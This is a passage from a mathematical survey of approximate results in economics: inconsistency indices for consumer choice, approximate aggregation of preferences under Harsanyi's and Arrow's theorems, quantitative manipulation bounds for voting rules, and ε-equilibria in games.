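This makes the number precise, but it measures the largest saving on one purchase rather than total waste. In the example, one utility function makes the first purchase exactly optimal and the second inefficient by just over 20%. She spent the same amount each time, so by that function she wasted about 10% of her total spending. No utility function reduces the total below 10%, because breaking the cycle requires an inefficiency of at least 20% in the second purchase or 50% in the first.

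Polisson and Quah also explain why a consumer who could have saved money by swapping bundles is not necessarily irrational. Suppose someone buys one unit each of two goods when both prices are 1, and two units of each when both prices are 2. Swapping the bundles would cut the total cost from 10 to 8, yet the purchases satisfy GARP. The consumer may want more food during a festival, when prices happen to be high. The 35% in Echenique's example is therefore not a better estimate of waste than the 20%.

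The cost interpretation fits shopping data best, because people can spend what they save on groceries on other things. Participants in an experiment usually can't keep what they don't spend, so Polisson and Quah interpret 1 minus the index as the share of a budget that the experimenter could take away in some round without making the participant worse off, if the participant chose well with what was left. For an index of 0.8, that share is about 20%. Neither interpretation answers the objection about Alice and Bob, because a bound on the worst purchase doesn't show how often bad purchases occur.

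Echenique also points out that a consumer can violate GARP and still have a CCEI of 1. Chen, Lanier and Quah give an example of a consumer who buys (4, 4) at prices (2, 1) and (2, 5) at prices (1, 2), spending 12 each time. At the first prices (2, 5) would have cost 9, and at the second (4, 4) would have cost 12, so there is a cycle with one strict step. Any e below 1 breaks the cycle. If the first purchase had contained slightly less of the first good and more of the second, at the same total cost, it would have cost more than 12 at the second prices, and there would be no cycle.

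They prove that every index has a problem of this kind. No index can both change continuously with the data and give a perfect score only to purchases that satisfy GARP, because lists of purchases that satisfy GARP can converge to one that violates it. The CCEI is continuous, so it gives some violations a perfect score, but arbitrarily small changes to the bundles would remove those violations. The conflict disappears for some narrower families of utility functions, including expected utility with a concave utility for money, because the lists of purchases that these families rationalise form a closed set.

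### The index as a noticeable difference

Dziewulski (2018), in *Just-noticeable difference as a behavioural foundation of the critical cost-efficiency index*, returns to Luce's idea and interprets the CCEI without referring to waste. He assumes that the consumer has a true preference but can't always tell similar bundles apart. She can reliably notice when every good in a bundle increases by at least a factor of λ. The smallest λ that can explain her purchases (strictly, the limit of the values that can) is 1 divided by the CCEI. For a CCEI of 0.8 it is 1.25, so she may overlook improvements of up to 25%.

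Noticeable differences rule out certain cycles. Suppose the consumer buys x when she could have afforded λy, a version of y that is λ times as large. If λy was better than x, she didn't notice. But λy is noticeably better than y, so x must truly be better than y. True preference has no cycles, so these comparisons can't form one either. She can afford λy exactly when y costs at most 1/λ of what she spends, so this no-cycle condition is the same as e-GARP with e = 1/λ, apart from ties.

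Dziewulski (2021), in *A comprehensive revealed preference approach to approximate utility maximisation*, places this in a more general theorem about choices from any kind of menu. A researcher first specifies which options are obviously better than others. A choice of x then reveals a strict preference over y if something obviously better than y was available. Under a technical condition, these strict preferences have no cycles if and only if the person maximises some utility function to within a threshold:

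u(x) + δ(y) ≥ u(y) for every available y.

The threshold δ(y) may depend on the option the person passes up, and the theorem doesn't limit its size. GARP forbids any cycle with at least one strict step, whereas this condition forbids only cycles in which every step is strict. Echenique's consumer fails even this weaker test if "obviously better" means "larger", but passes if it means "more than 25% larger in every good".

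Dziewulski's interpretation shows that each score corresponds to a coherent model of a person, and that the model doesn't depend on budgets being linear. It doesn't show that poor discrimination caused the inconsistency. On this interpretation, the consumer in the example bought (1, 0) when she could have had (0.5, 1), which is 25% larger than a bundle she truly likes better than (1, 0). She may have overlooked this or changed her mind between the two purchases. Bob's purchases fit the same model with the same 25%, although we constructed them from two different preferences.

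If the index measured a general ability to tell options apart, people who score low in one setting should tend to score low in another. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, scored 1,055 shoppers in China on their supermarket purchases and on their decisions about risky investments in an experiment. They found no correlation between the two sets of scores, using the CCEI or any of three other indices. In a second experiment, with 302 people, scores for tasks about risk, sharing and food were moderately correlated. The noticeable-difference model can accommodate these results, since psychologists also find that thresholds differ between kinds of stimulus. But then we can't assume that a person's score in one setting carries over to another.

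### Other ways to score inconsistency

Four other indices measure the violations differently.

The *Houtman–Maks index* is the largest share of the purchases that together satisfy GARP. It equals 100% only when the full set of purchases satisfies GARP, so it can't be continuous. In the example with (4, 4) and (2, 5), an arbitrarily small change in one bundle raises the index from 50% to 100%.

*Varian's index* allows a separate fraction e for each purchase and measures the smallest overall reduction in the budgets that removes all cycles. Polisson and Quah's theorem also covers separate fractions, so it still guarantees a utility function. They point out that the CCEI, Varian's index and the Houtman–Maks index are different ways of combining these fractions into one score.

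The *money pump index*, from a 2011 paper by Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum, measures how much money a trader could extract from a cycle. In the two-purchase example, the consumer's first purchase shows that she would pay at least 0.5 to exchange (1, 0) for (0.4, 0.8), and her second shows that she would pay at least 0.2 to exchange them back. The trader gains 0.7, which is 35% of her total spending of 2. She would have saved the same amount by buying each bundle at the other's prices. For a whole list of purchases, the index is the mean or median over all cycles.

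The *minimum cost index*, which Mark Dean and Daniel Martin proposed in 2016, is the lowest total cost of removing enough revealed preferences to leave no cycles, divided by total spending. The cost of removing a revealed preference is how much cheaper the other bundle would have been than the chosen one.

The table applies all five indices to the ten purchases that we gave Alice and Bob.

| Index | Alice | Bob |
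|---|---|---|
| CCEI | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Houtman–Maks (share of purchases kept) | 90% | 50% |
| Varian (average reduction in the budgets) | 5% | 10% |
| Money pump (mean over two-purchase cycles) | 35% | 35% |
| Minimum cost | 10% | 50% |

Alice has 5 two-purchase cycles and Bob has 25, all equally severe. The money pump index averages the severity of the cycles instead of counting them, so it distinguishes the two people no better than the CCEI does. The minimum cost index differs most between them because it adds up the cost of breaking each cycle.

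Varian's index depends on how we combine the reductions. If we average them, the smallest average reduction that removes Alice's cycles comes from cutting one budget by 50%, and for Bob it comes from cutting five budgets by 20% each, so Alice counts as more rational. If we square the reductions before averaging them, one 50% cut adds more to the index than five 20% cuts. We then minimise Alice's index by cutting five of her budgets by 20% each too, and both people score 0.02. The theorem about e-GARP gives no reason to prefer one formula over the other.

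The CCEI has been popular in large part because it is easy to compute. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) notes that no known algorithm is guaranteed to compute some of the alternatives, including Dean and Martin's index, in polynomial time. In practice, integer programming often solves these problems quickly. The task is also easier with only two goods, because any violation of GARP then includes a cycle of just two purchases.

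The CCEI also adapts easily to narrower theories. We can ask for the highest e at which some expected utility function, rather than any increasing function, rationalises the purchases. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) does this for a series of increasingly strict theories, so each fall in the score measures how much worse the theory fits when one more requirement is added. If a person scored 0.95 for utility maximisation in general and 0.90 for expected utility, the extra requirements of expected utility would account for the 0.05 difference. An alternative index based on distances between bundles leads to broadly the same conclusions, but no exact method is known for calculating it for expected utility. Other researchers have built indices from the first-order conditions for an optimum.

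### Estimating the money pump index

The mean and median money pump are difficult to calculate because the number of possible cycles grows quickly with the number of purchases. With 25 purchases, there are about 1.2 trillion possible cycles of length ten. Smeulders and colleagues proved in 2013 that calculating either figure exactly is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. Researchers have therefore considered only short cycles, or reported the largest and smallest values, which are easier to find.

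Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, estimates the mean by sampling. His method puts the purchases in a random order and extracts two kinds of cycle. One is any pair of purchases. The other is a run of three or more consecutive purchases, with a step from the last back to the first. For n purchases, this gives (n − 1)² cycles, which a computer can check in about n² operations.

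Short cycles come up too often in such a sample. Every pair of purchases appears in all n! orders, but a cycle of j ≥ 3 purchases appears in only j × (n − j + 1)! of them. Kader corrects for this by dividing each cycle's weight by the number of orders in which it appears. He proves that the weighted average over all orders equals the mean money pump, so the average over a random sample converges to it as the sample grows. The same weights give the median.

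In an example with three purchases, the cycles that violate GARP have values of 0.250, 0.125 and 0.200. The two-purchase cycles appear in all six orderings of the purchases, and the three-purchase cycle appears in three. After the correction, each cycle contributes equally, so the result is their ordinary mean, 0.192.

Kader then applied the method to the grocery purchases of 396 households that violated GARP. Their estimated mean money pumps averaged 0.0607, compared with 0.0610 when he used only cycles of up to four purchases, so the earlier shortcut was accurate for these data. Sampling is more useful for longer records, where even cycles of four purchases become numerous. But if a consumer's only violations were in very long cycles, a random order would rarely contain one, and an accurate estimate could require an impractically large sample.

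## Combining the preferences of many people

The theorems so far concern one person. When a group has to choose, we must also ask how its preferences should depend on those of its members. John Harsanyi and Kenneth Arrow each proved a theorem about this in the 1950s, and the approximate versions of the two differ greatly. Harsanyi's theorem is about utilities, so we can again measure how far one utility function lies from another. Arrow's is about rankings, which have no such distance, so researchers count how often a voting rule violates one of Arrow's conditions.

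### Harsanyi's theorem

Suppose the members of a group, and a planner who chooses for them, all maximise expected utility over the same lotteries. Harsanyi's axiom, Pareto indifference, requires the planner to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. His theorem concludes that the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant:

u₀(p) = a₁u₁(p) + … + a_N u_N(p) + b.

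Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), and later writers supplied several others.

The relaxed axiom allows the planner to value two lotteries differently when every member is indifferent between them, but by at most ε on the planner's own utility scale. Nascimento proves that a planner satisfies this condition if and only if u₀ is within ε/2 of some weighted sum. His proof uses the minimax theorem from game theory. A shorter proof uses the Hahn–Banach theorem, which is about extending linear functions.

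We describe a move from one lottery to another by the change in each prize's probability. For example, moving from a coin toss between prizes 1 and 2 to getting prize 3 for certain is the change d = (−½, −½, +1). Its size ‖d‖ is the total probability moved, here 1. No change between two lotteries is larger than 1, and every change of size 1 or less takes some lottery to another. Because the planner maximises expected utility, the planner's gain U(d) depends only on d and is linear in d. The proof has four steps.

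1. Take the changes that leave every member indifferent. By the relaxed axiom, |U(d)| ≤ ε‖d‖ for all of them, since we can scale any such change up or down to size 1.
2. By the Hahn–Banach theorem, some linear function E, defined for all changes, equals U on these and satisfies |E(d)| ≤ ε‖d‖ everywhere.
3. The difference U − E is zero whenever every member's gain is zero. By a standard result in linear algebra, it must be a weighted sum of the members' gains.
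4. The planner's gain therefore differs from that weighted sum by E(d), which is at most ε for any two lotteries. Choosing the constant b so that the error is centred on zero halves it to ε/2.

The converse holds because, if the planner's gain is always within ε of a weighted sum of the members' gains, it is within ε of zero when all of those gains are zero.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of people or prizes. The bound for one person's lotteries grew with the number of prizes because that person's utility didn't have to be linear between the sure prizes. Here we assume that everyone maximises expected utility exactly, so the error is linear and is largest between two sure prizes. The approximate theorem relaxes only one of Harsanyi's assumptions, and the result depends heavily on the others.

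A small example, adapted from one of Nascimento's, shows the theorem at work. A planner has to decide how to use an empty site.

| | Park | Library | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's utility | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben's utility | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Planner's utility | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

Ann and Ben are both indifferent between the library and the market, but the planner prefers the market by 0.1, so ε = 0.1. Multiplying Ben's utility by 0.95 gives 0, 0.95 and 0.95, all within 0.05 of the planner's utility. If a suitable constant is added, any weight on Ben between 0.9 and 1 fits equally well, so the relaxed axiom determines the weights only roughly. If the planner instead gave the library a utility of 0, the planner would care mainly about a difference that matters to neither Ann nor Ben. ε would then be 1, the planner's whole scale, and the guarantee would be vacuous.

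### Which weights?

Pareto indifference allows negative weights. For example, if a group has only one member and the planner's utility is the negative of that member's, the planner satisfies Pareto indifference exactly, with a weight of −1. Ruling out negative weights requires the stronger relaxed axiom described at the start, under which the planner may rate x below y by at most ε when every member finds x at least as good as y. Nascimento proves that a planner satisfies this axiom if and only if the planner's utility is within ε/2 of a weighted sum of the members' utilities with no negative weights.

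We can think of his proof as a game. One player chooses non-negative weights to keep the error small. The other chooses lotteries x and y to make it large, where the error is

[u₀(y) − u₀(x)] + a₁[u₁(x) − u₁(y)] + … + a_N[u_N(x) − u_N(y)].

By the minimax theorem, the outcome is the same if the second player moves first. That player will avoid any pair in which some member prefers y to x, because the first player would respond by putting an enormous weight on that member. This leaves pairs in which every member finds x at least as good as y, and the first player's best response to these is to set all the weights to zero. The remaining error is u₀(y) − u₀(x), the planner's violation of the axiom. So with finitely many prizes, the smallest achievable error between two lotteries exactly equals the largest violation.

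Requiring every weight to be strictly positive adds little to an approximate theorem. If a planner adopts Ann's utility and ignores everyone else, then for any ε > 0 the planner's utility is within ε of a weighted sum that gives the others tiny positive weights. The theorem therefore can't be used to distinguish this dictatorship from a very unequal form of utilitarianism.

The theorem doesn't require us to compare one member's utility with another's. If we multiply Ben's utility by ten, we can divide his weight by ten to compensate, and only the planner's scale affects ε. Nascimento contrasts this with another relaxation, in which the planner must follow the members only when each prefers x by at least a personal threshold εᵢ. The bound is then a₁ε₁ + … + a_Nε_N, which depends on the weights and so requires comparisons between people.

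Harsanyi's setting also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Philippe Mongin showed that if the members' beliefs and tastes are both sufficiently varied (formally, linearly independent), a planner who satisfies the exact Pareto condition has to adopt one member's tastes and one member's beliefs. Nascimento shows that the conclusion about beliefs can fail when the condition is relaxed slightly. Suppose every member's utility for each outcome is within 0.05 of Ann's. A planner who takes Ann's tastes and averages everyone's probabilities is then within 0.05 of the average of the members' expected utilities, and satisfies the relaxed condition with ε = 0.1. Mongin's theorem applies even when the differences in taste are minute, and in such cases a small tolerance is enough for the planner to avoid adopting one member's beliefs.

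### Arrow's theorem and rare cycles

Arrow's impossibility theorem is harder to avoid. It generalises a paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If three voters rank three candidates abc, bca and cab, one majority prefers a to b, another prefers b to c, and a third prefers c to a.

Arrow asked whether some other rule could avoid such cycles. He required independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), meaning that the group's ranking of a and b depends only on how each voter ranks those two. He also required unanimity, meaning that if every voter prefers a to b, the group does too. He proved that with three or more candidates, every non-dictatorial rule that satisfies both conditions produces a cycle for at least one profile (a list of all the voters' rankings).

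A single profile of rankings that produces a cycle may not matter much. With three candidates there are six possible rankings, so if n voters choose among them at random, Arrow's theorem guarantees only a 6⁻ⁿ probability of a cycle. For 20 voters, that is about one in 3.7 quadrillion. Mossel (2009) points out in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* that one could therefore argue that the theorem fails in practice.

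In 2002 Gil Kalai asked whether a rule that rarely produces cycles must be close to a bad rule, with both "rarely" and "close" measured over random profiles. In this literature δ is the probability of a cycle and ε is the share of profiles on which the rule differs from the nearest rule that never produces cycles, so the letters have swapped roles. The question is how small δ must be to guarantee a given ε, whatever the number of voters.

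Mossel first listed all the rules that satisfy IIA and never produce cycles. Each sorts the candidates into fixed tiers and always ranks a higher tier above a lower one. Within a tier of three or more, the group's ranking is one particular voter's ranking or its reverse. Within a tier of two, the rule can use any method to rank the two candidates. A rule with few cycles need not be close to a dictatorship, since it may put the same candidate first almost every time.

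Kalai had answered his own question for three candidates when the rule is balanced, meaning that each candidate in a pair is equally likely to win. In that case δ = Cε for some constant C. Mossel proved a version for all rules that satisfy IIA, with

δ = exp(−C/ε²¹).

This bound doesn't depend on the number of voters, but it is extremely small. If C were 1, a distance of ε = 0.1 would guarantee a probability of cycles of e^(−10²¹), which is below 6⁻ⁿ for any electorate of fewer than 5 × 10²⁰ people. Mossel also has a bound that falls with the cube of the number of voters. For 100 voters and a distance of 0.1, it guarantees about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, compared with 10⁻⁷⁸ from the exact theorem.

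Keller (2010), in *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, improved the general result to δ = Cε³ for three candidates and C(ε/k²)³ for k candidates. So if the probability of a cycle is δ, the distance ε is at most proportional to the cube root of δ. Keller showed that this rate is the best possible, up to logarithmic factors. However, the constant C is extremely small because the proof relies on Mossel's bound when ε is large.

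An example of the kind Keller used shows where the cube comes from. Suppose the group always ranks a above b. It ranks b above c only when b wins by at least a margin that random votes would reach with probability ε, and it ranks c above a only when c wins by at least the same margin. This rule is ε away from one that never produces cycles, because we could make c always beat b. A cycle requires both large margins at once, but only a third of the voters who prefer b to c also prefer c to a, so each result makes the other less likely. With many voters, the probability of a cycle is about 0.25% when ε is 10%, and about 3 in a million when ε is 1%.

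### How Fourier analysis enters

IIA splits the rule into three separate contests. Let f, g and h equal +1 if the group prefers a to b, b to c and c to a respectively, and −1 otherwise. There is a cycle exactly when all three are equal. Since (1 + fg + gh + hf)/4 is 1 in that case and 0 in every other, the probability of a cycle is

¼(1 + E[fg] + E[gh] + E[hf]),

where E stands for the average over random profiles.

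We can calculate these averages with the Fourier–Walsh expansion, which writes f as a sum with one term for each set of voters. Each term is a coefficient times the product of those voters' choices (each +1 or −1). The squared coefficients add up to 1, so we can think of them as weights. A voter who prefers a to b is more likely than not to prefer c to b, and the correlation between the two choices is −1/3. The contribution of a set of s voters to E[fg] is therefore (−1/3)ˢ times the product of its coefficients in f and g.

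For a rule that treats the candidates alike, f, g and h are the same function and only sets with an odd number of voters have any weight. If single voters have a total weight of W, each of the three averages is at least −W/3 − (1 − W)/27, because larger sets contribute at most 1/27 of their weight in the negative direction. The probability of a cycle is then at least

(2/9)(1 − W).

So if cycles occur in at most 1% of profiles, single voters have at least 95.5% of the weight. Ehud Friedgut, Kalai and Assaf Naor proved the last step of the argument, which is itself an "almost implies near" theorem. Under their theorem, a function that takes only the values +1 and −1 and has nearly all its weight on single voters must almost always equal one voter's choice or its opposite.

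The constants are much better for rules that people would seriously propose. Under majority rule, the probability that a random profile produces a cycle among three candidates approaches 8.8% as the number of voters grows. Mossel (2020) explains in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* that, in the limit, no rule can make cycles less likely if it decides each pair of candidates separately, is balanced (favours neither candidate) and gives every voter little influence.

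Unbalanced rules need other tools, because the empty set of voters then has weight too. In one case, one voter swings the contest between a and b, and a different voter swings the one between b and c, each with a probability above η. An inequality of Christer Borell's implies that both voters are decisive at the same time with a probability of at least η³. At least one of the 36 combinations of their rankings then creates a cycle, so cycles have a probability of at least η³/36. In the remaining cases at most one voter matters much, and Mossel compares the rest of the electorate with a normal distribution.

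Many real voting rules avoid cycles by violating IIA. Noam Nisan showed how to extend the quantitative theorem to them. Suppose a rule always produces a ranking, but its ordering of a and b can change when voters change only their views on other candidates. If such changes are rare, we can define a second rule that orders a and b as the first does in most profiles with the same votes on that pair. The second rule satisfies IIA exactly and seldom disagrees with the first, so it seldom produces cycles and the theorem applies to it.

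### How often can a voter gain by lying?

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a related theorem about rules that choose a single winner. If at least three candidates can win and the rule isn't a dictatorship, then for some combination of voters' rankings, at least one voter can get a result they prefer by reporting a false ranking. For example, the Borda count gives candidates more points the higher a voter ranks them. If one voter ranks four candidates abcd and another ranks them cadb, a wins. The second voter can make c win by reporting cdba.

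*A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) derived an approximate version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from Arrow's theorem. It first proved that if voters can rarely gain by lying, the choice between two candidates rarely depends on how voters rank the third. It then used the voting rule to construct pairwise contests that satisfy IIA and rarely produce a cycle, and applied the results of Kalai, Mossel and Keller. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011) later covered any number of candidates. In the table, n is the number of voters, k the number of candidates, and ε the rule's distance from the exceptions to the theorem.

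| Result | Rules covered | What the bound applies to | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedgut and colleagues | 3 candidates | Chance that a random false ranking helps, added over voters | Cε⁶ |
| Friedgut and colleagues | 3 candidates, treated alike | The same | C′ε² |
| Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel | 4 or more candidates, treated alike | Chance that reshuffling four neighbouring candidates on one ballot helps | ε²/(10⁹n⁴k³⁴) |
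| Mossel and Rácz | 3 or more candidates | Share of profiles in which someone can gain | ε¹⁵/(10³⁹n⁶⁷k¹⁶⁶) |

Mossel and Rácz did not try to optimise their constants. With three candidates and ε = 0.1, their bound is below 6⁻ⁿ until there are about 400 voters, so the exact theorem gives a better guarantee for smaller groups. For comparison, under plurality voting a single voter can change the result only if the two leading candidates are within about a vote of each other, which happens in a share of profiles of the order of 1/√n.

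Because the bound is a polynomial, a computer that tries random lies will succeed often enough to undermine a defence that some computer scientists had hoped would protect elections. They wanted voting rules under which finding a useful lie is computationally hard, but such rules protect only the hardest profiles. Friedgut and colleagues add that even if a few voters have a useful lie available, most might not.

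### The trouble with random votes

All these probabilities assume that voters choose their rankings independently and that every ranking is equally likely. Real voters share information and loyalties, and some candidates are more popular than others. Friedgut and colleagues note that no quantitative theorem can hold for every distribution of votes, because for any rule, some distribution includes only profiles in which nobody gains by lying.

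Mossel's later work extends the quantitative Arrow theorem to any distribution that gives every ranking a positive probability, provided that voters are independent and all follow the same distribution. This is a weaker answer than it seems, because when distance is measured by a lopsided distribution, a rule can be close to a bad rule without being bad itself. Suppose each of 1,001 voters has a 10% chance of ranking the candidates abc and otherwise ranks them at random. Each voter then prefers a to b with probability 55%, and likewise b to c and a to c. Majority rule returns the ranking abc more than 99.7% of the time, so it almost never produces a cycle. The theorem still holds because majority rule is now very close to a rule that returns abc whatever the votes are, but that closeness is no reason to object to majority rule.

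Another approach is to start from the worst possible profile and add a little random noise to each ballot. Lirong Xia introduced this approach to voting theory in *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020), and showed that the conflict between treating voters alike, treating candidates alike and always choosing a single winner fades as the electorate grows. In *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited* (2022), Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas found that IIA still fails with noise under every rule they studied. The profiles that violate it fill whole regions, so a little noise doesn't move a profile out of them. Profiles in which a small group can gain by lying are close to the boundaries between one winner and another, and noise usually moves a profile away from those boundaries. This is compatible with the quantitative theorems, because a probability of the order of 1/√n also tends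 to zero, though slowly.

Flanigan and colleagues found that noise in voters' opinions removes Arrow's impossibility with high probability, but for a trivial reason connected with how Arrow defined a dictatorship. They leave open whether noise also removes the impossibility in a slightly stronger version of his theorem. They also warn that some guarantees hold only for enormous electorates if the noise rarely changes a voter's opinions drastically, which is the realistic case.

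### Scoring a rule on actual ballots

Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, measure how badly a rule violates the axioms on a given profile, so they don't need to choose a distribution. For IIA, they remove each candidate in turn, run the rule again, and count how many swaps of adjacent candidates separate the new ranking from the old one. They divide the total number of swaps by the largest possible total and subtract the result from 1 to get the score. For unanimity, they find the pair of candidates whose order in the result is shared by the smallest fraction of voters, M. The score is M/(1 − M) if M is below one half, and 1 otherwise.

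They applied both scores to 1,070 Scottish local elections. The table shows one of these, a 2022 election in Renfrewshire with five candidates, where the total can be at most 30 swaps.

| Rule | Swaps | IIA score | Unanimity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 2 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| One point for each of a voter's top two | 2 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| One point for each of a voter's top three | 3 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
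| Plurality | 6 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Single transferable vote | 8 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

A unanimity score of 0.44 means that plurality ranked some pair of candidates in an order that only about 31% of voters shared. Across all the elections, the Borda count most often had the highest scores. The single transferable vote, which Scotland uses, is at a disadvantage here because it is designed to fill several seats, and Sana and colleagues had to turn its results into a ranking. They decline to call the two axioms standards of fairness, since a stable, majoritarian rule may give minorities too little representation.

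These scores describe real elections, but no approximate version of Arrow's theorem has yet been proved for them. Sana and colleagues prove that a rule is a dictatorship if and only if its IIA score is 1 and its unanimity score is above 0 on every profile, which restates Arrow's theorem. With five candidates, the IIA score moves in steps of 1/30, so a rule that always scores above 29/30 must score 1. Sana and colleagues don't establish how close to a dictatorship a rule must be if it scores at least 0.9 on every profile.

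## Games with almost best replies and almost common knowledge

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns a voter who might gain by changing a ballot. Game theorists ask more generally whether people can gain by changing their choices when their results depend on each other's choices. A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can raise their expected payoff by changing only their own strategy. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may choose among their actions at random.

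In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy, so each player ε-maximises against the others. The idea comes from Roy Radner's 1980 paper on collusion between firms. As with utility, ε is meaningful only relative to a scale, so payoffs here run from 0 to 1 unless stated otherwise.

### Almost an equilibrium, or near one?

*On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* (Etessami and Yannakakis, 2010) distinguishes strategies that are almost an equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain much by changing strategy alone, from strategies that are near one, meaning that their probabilities are close to those of an exact equilibrium.

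Strategies near an equilibrium are also almost an equilibrium. Suppose Ann and Ben each shift at most a share α of their probability away from an exact equilibrium. According to *On Nash-Equilibria of Approximation-Stable Games*, by Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues, neither can gain more than 3α by switching strategies. Ben's shift can raise the payoff of Ann's best alternative by α and lower that of her current strategy by α, and her own shift can lower her payoff by another α.

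The converse fails even in very small games. Suppose Ann and Ben own competing shops, and each can keep prices high or cut them. The table gives Ann's payoff first.

| | Ben keeps prices high | Ben cuts prices |
|---|---|---|
| Ann keeps prices high | 0.99, 0.99 | 0, 1 |
| Ann cuts prices | 1, 0 | 0.01, 0.01 |

Each shop earns 0.01 more by cutting prices, whatever the other does, so in the only exact equilibrium both cut prices and earn 0.01. But if both keep prices high, neither can gain more than 0.01 by switching, so this is a 0.01-equilibrium. It is as far from the exact equilibrium as possible, and each shop earns 99 times as much.

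Repeating a game can make the required ε much smaller. If the payoffs 0.99 and 0.01 in the table become 0.8 and 0.2, cutting prices gains 0.2. Suppose the shops play 100 rounds, and each keeps prices high until the other cuts them, then cuts prices for good. Only a cut in the last round is profitable, and it adds 0.2/100 = 0.002 to the average payoff per round, so the plan is a 0.002-equilibrium. In an exact equilibrium, both shops cut prices in the last round because nobody can punish them afterwards. This removes the reason to hold back in the round before, and so on, so in every exact equilibrium both shops cut prices from the first round.

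### Why a small enough ε works in a fixed game

As ε shrinks, the ε-equilibria of a fixed finite game approach exact equilibria, but lengthening the game makes it a different game. In the first version of the shop game, a player who keeps prices high with probability h can gain 0.01h by cutting them, so h is at most 100ε in an ε-equilibrium. With ε = 0.0001, both shops cut prices at least 99% of the time.

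The general proof that ε-equilibria lie close to exact equilibria when ε is small uses compactness. If the claim failed for some distance δ, then for every positive whole number n there would be a 1/n-equilibrium at least δ away from every exact equilibrium. The set of possible strategies is closed and bounded, so a subsequence of these 1/n-equilibria would converge. Payoffs change continuously with the probabilities, so no player could gain by changing strategy at the limit, which would make it an exact equilibrium. But the subsequence would come closer than δ to it, which is a contradiction.

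This is an instance of Anderson's general principle, and it gives no bound on how small ε must be. Etessami and Yannakakis constructed games with three or more players and a single exact equilibrium in which an ε-equilibrium can be at a distance of almost 1, the maximum, from it even when ε is doubly exponentially small. Writing out such an ε takes a number of digits that grows exponentially with the size of the game.

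The construction uses the fact that, if Ann has two opponents, her expected payoff can depend on the product of the probabilities of their actions. A game can therefore force one probability to be proportional to the square of another. Starting from ½ and squaring ten times gives a number below 10⁻³⁰⁸. One player's choice can then depend on which of two such numbers is larger, and an error that barely changes anyone's payoff can reverse that choice.

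For two-player games, by contrast, Etessami and Yannakakis prove that for any distance δ there is a sufficient ε whose number of digits is at most polynomial in the size of the game and of δ. That ε can still be tiny. If cutting prices gained only 10⁻²⁰, ε would have to be smaller than that, but the payoffs would also take 20 digits to write down.

Finding a nearby exact equilibrium is also hard. Computing an ε-equilibrium belongs to PPAD, a class of search problems between P and NP. But with three or more players, locating an exact equilibrium is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots, √d₁ + … + √dₙ, is at most a given whole number. When Etessami and Yannakakis wrote, researchers had been trying since the 1970s to find out whether that problem is in NP. The difficulty remains even if the game has only one equilibrium and we need just one of its probabilities, to within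 any fixed error below ½.

We can get a simple rate when the solution we want is a fixed point x* of a contraction, a function F that shrinks all distances by at least some factor β < 1. By the triangle inequality,

|x − x*| ≤ |x − F(x)| + |F(x) − F(x*)| ≤ |x − F(x)| + β|x − x*|,

so |x − x*| ≤ |x − F(x)|/(1 − β). If β = 0.9, a point that F moves by 0.01 is within 0.1 of the fixed point. Nash proved his theorem with a function whose fixed points are the equilibria, but it isn't a contraction.

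How much this matters depends on how the equilibrium is used. An ε-equilibrium can be a reasonable prediction, since no player can gain much by deviating from it. But if an economist predicts exact equilibrium play and people only almost maximise, their behaviour may be very different from the prediction.

### Games with predictable approximate play

Awasthi and colleagues study the games in which this can't happen. They call a two-player game (ε, Δ)-approximation stable if it has an exact equilibrium such that every ε-equilibrium is within Δ of it. They measure distance by the share of probability each player would have to shift to get from one equilibrium to the other, and take the larger of the two shares.

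Some familiar games do well by this standard. If each player has an action that is better by 1 whatever the other does, Δ = ε, compared with 100ε in the shop game. In matching pennies, Ann wins if two coins show the same side and Ben wins if they differ, and in equilibrium each shows heads half the time. If one of them is Δ away from that and the other is no further, someone can gain at least

Δ(1 + 2Δ)/(1 + 4Δ).

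For Δ = 0.1 this is 0.086, so if neither player can gain more than 0.08, both must show heads between 40% and 60% of the time. In rock-paper-scissors, Δ = 4ε for every ε up to 1/6.

Stability can't be much better than this in most games. If a player never uses some action in equilibrium, moving probability ε to it gives an ε-equilibrium at distance ε, so Δ is at least ε.

Stability also protects a prediction against errors in the payoffs. If an economist's figure for each payoff is off by at most η, an exact equilibrium of the real game is a 2η-equilibrium of the economist's model, because both payoffs in each comparison can be off by η. In a (2η, Δ)-stable model, the prediction is off by at most Δ. *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation-Stable Games* (2017) starts from the same concern and studies games that are stable when the payoffs change.

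Stable games are somewhat easier to solve. Every game with n actions per player has an ε-equilibrium in which each player uses only about (log n)/ε² actions. Awasthi and colleagues show that stable games need only about Δ² times as many, apart from a logarithmic term. If Δ is at most 2ε − 6ε², about 1/ε actions are enough for an approximate equilibrium of the same order, however large n is. These results assume that "almost" implies "near" at a particular ε, so applying them to a game requires showing that it is stable.

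### The electronic mail game

Most equilibrium analysis assumes that the game is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows what it is, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. Real people can check only a few of these levels. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that even many levels may not be almost as good as all of them.

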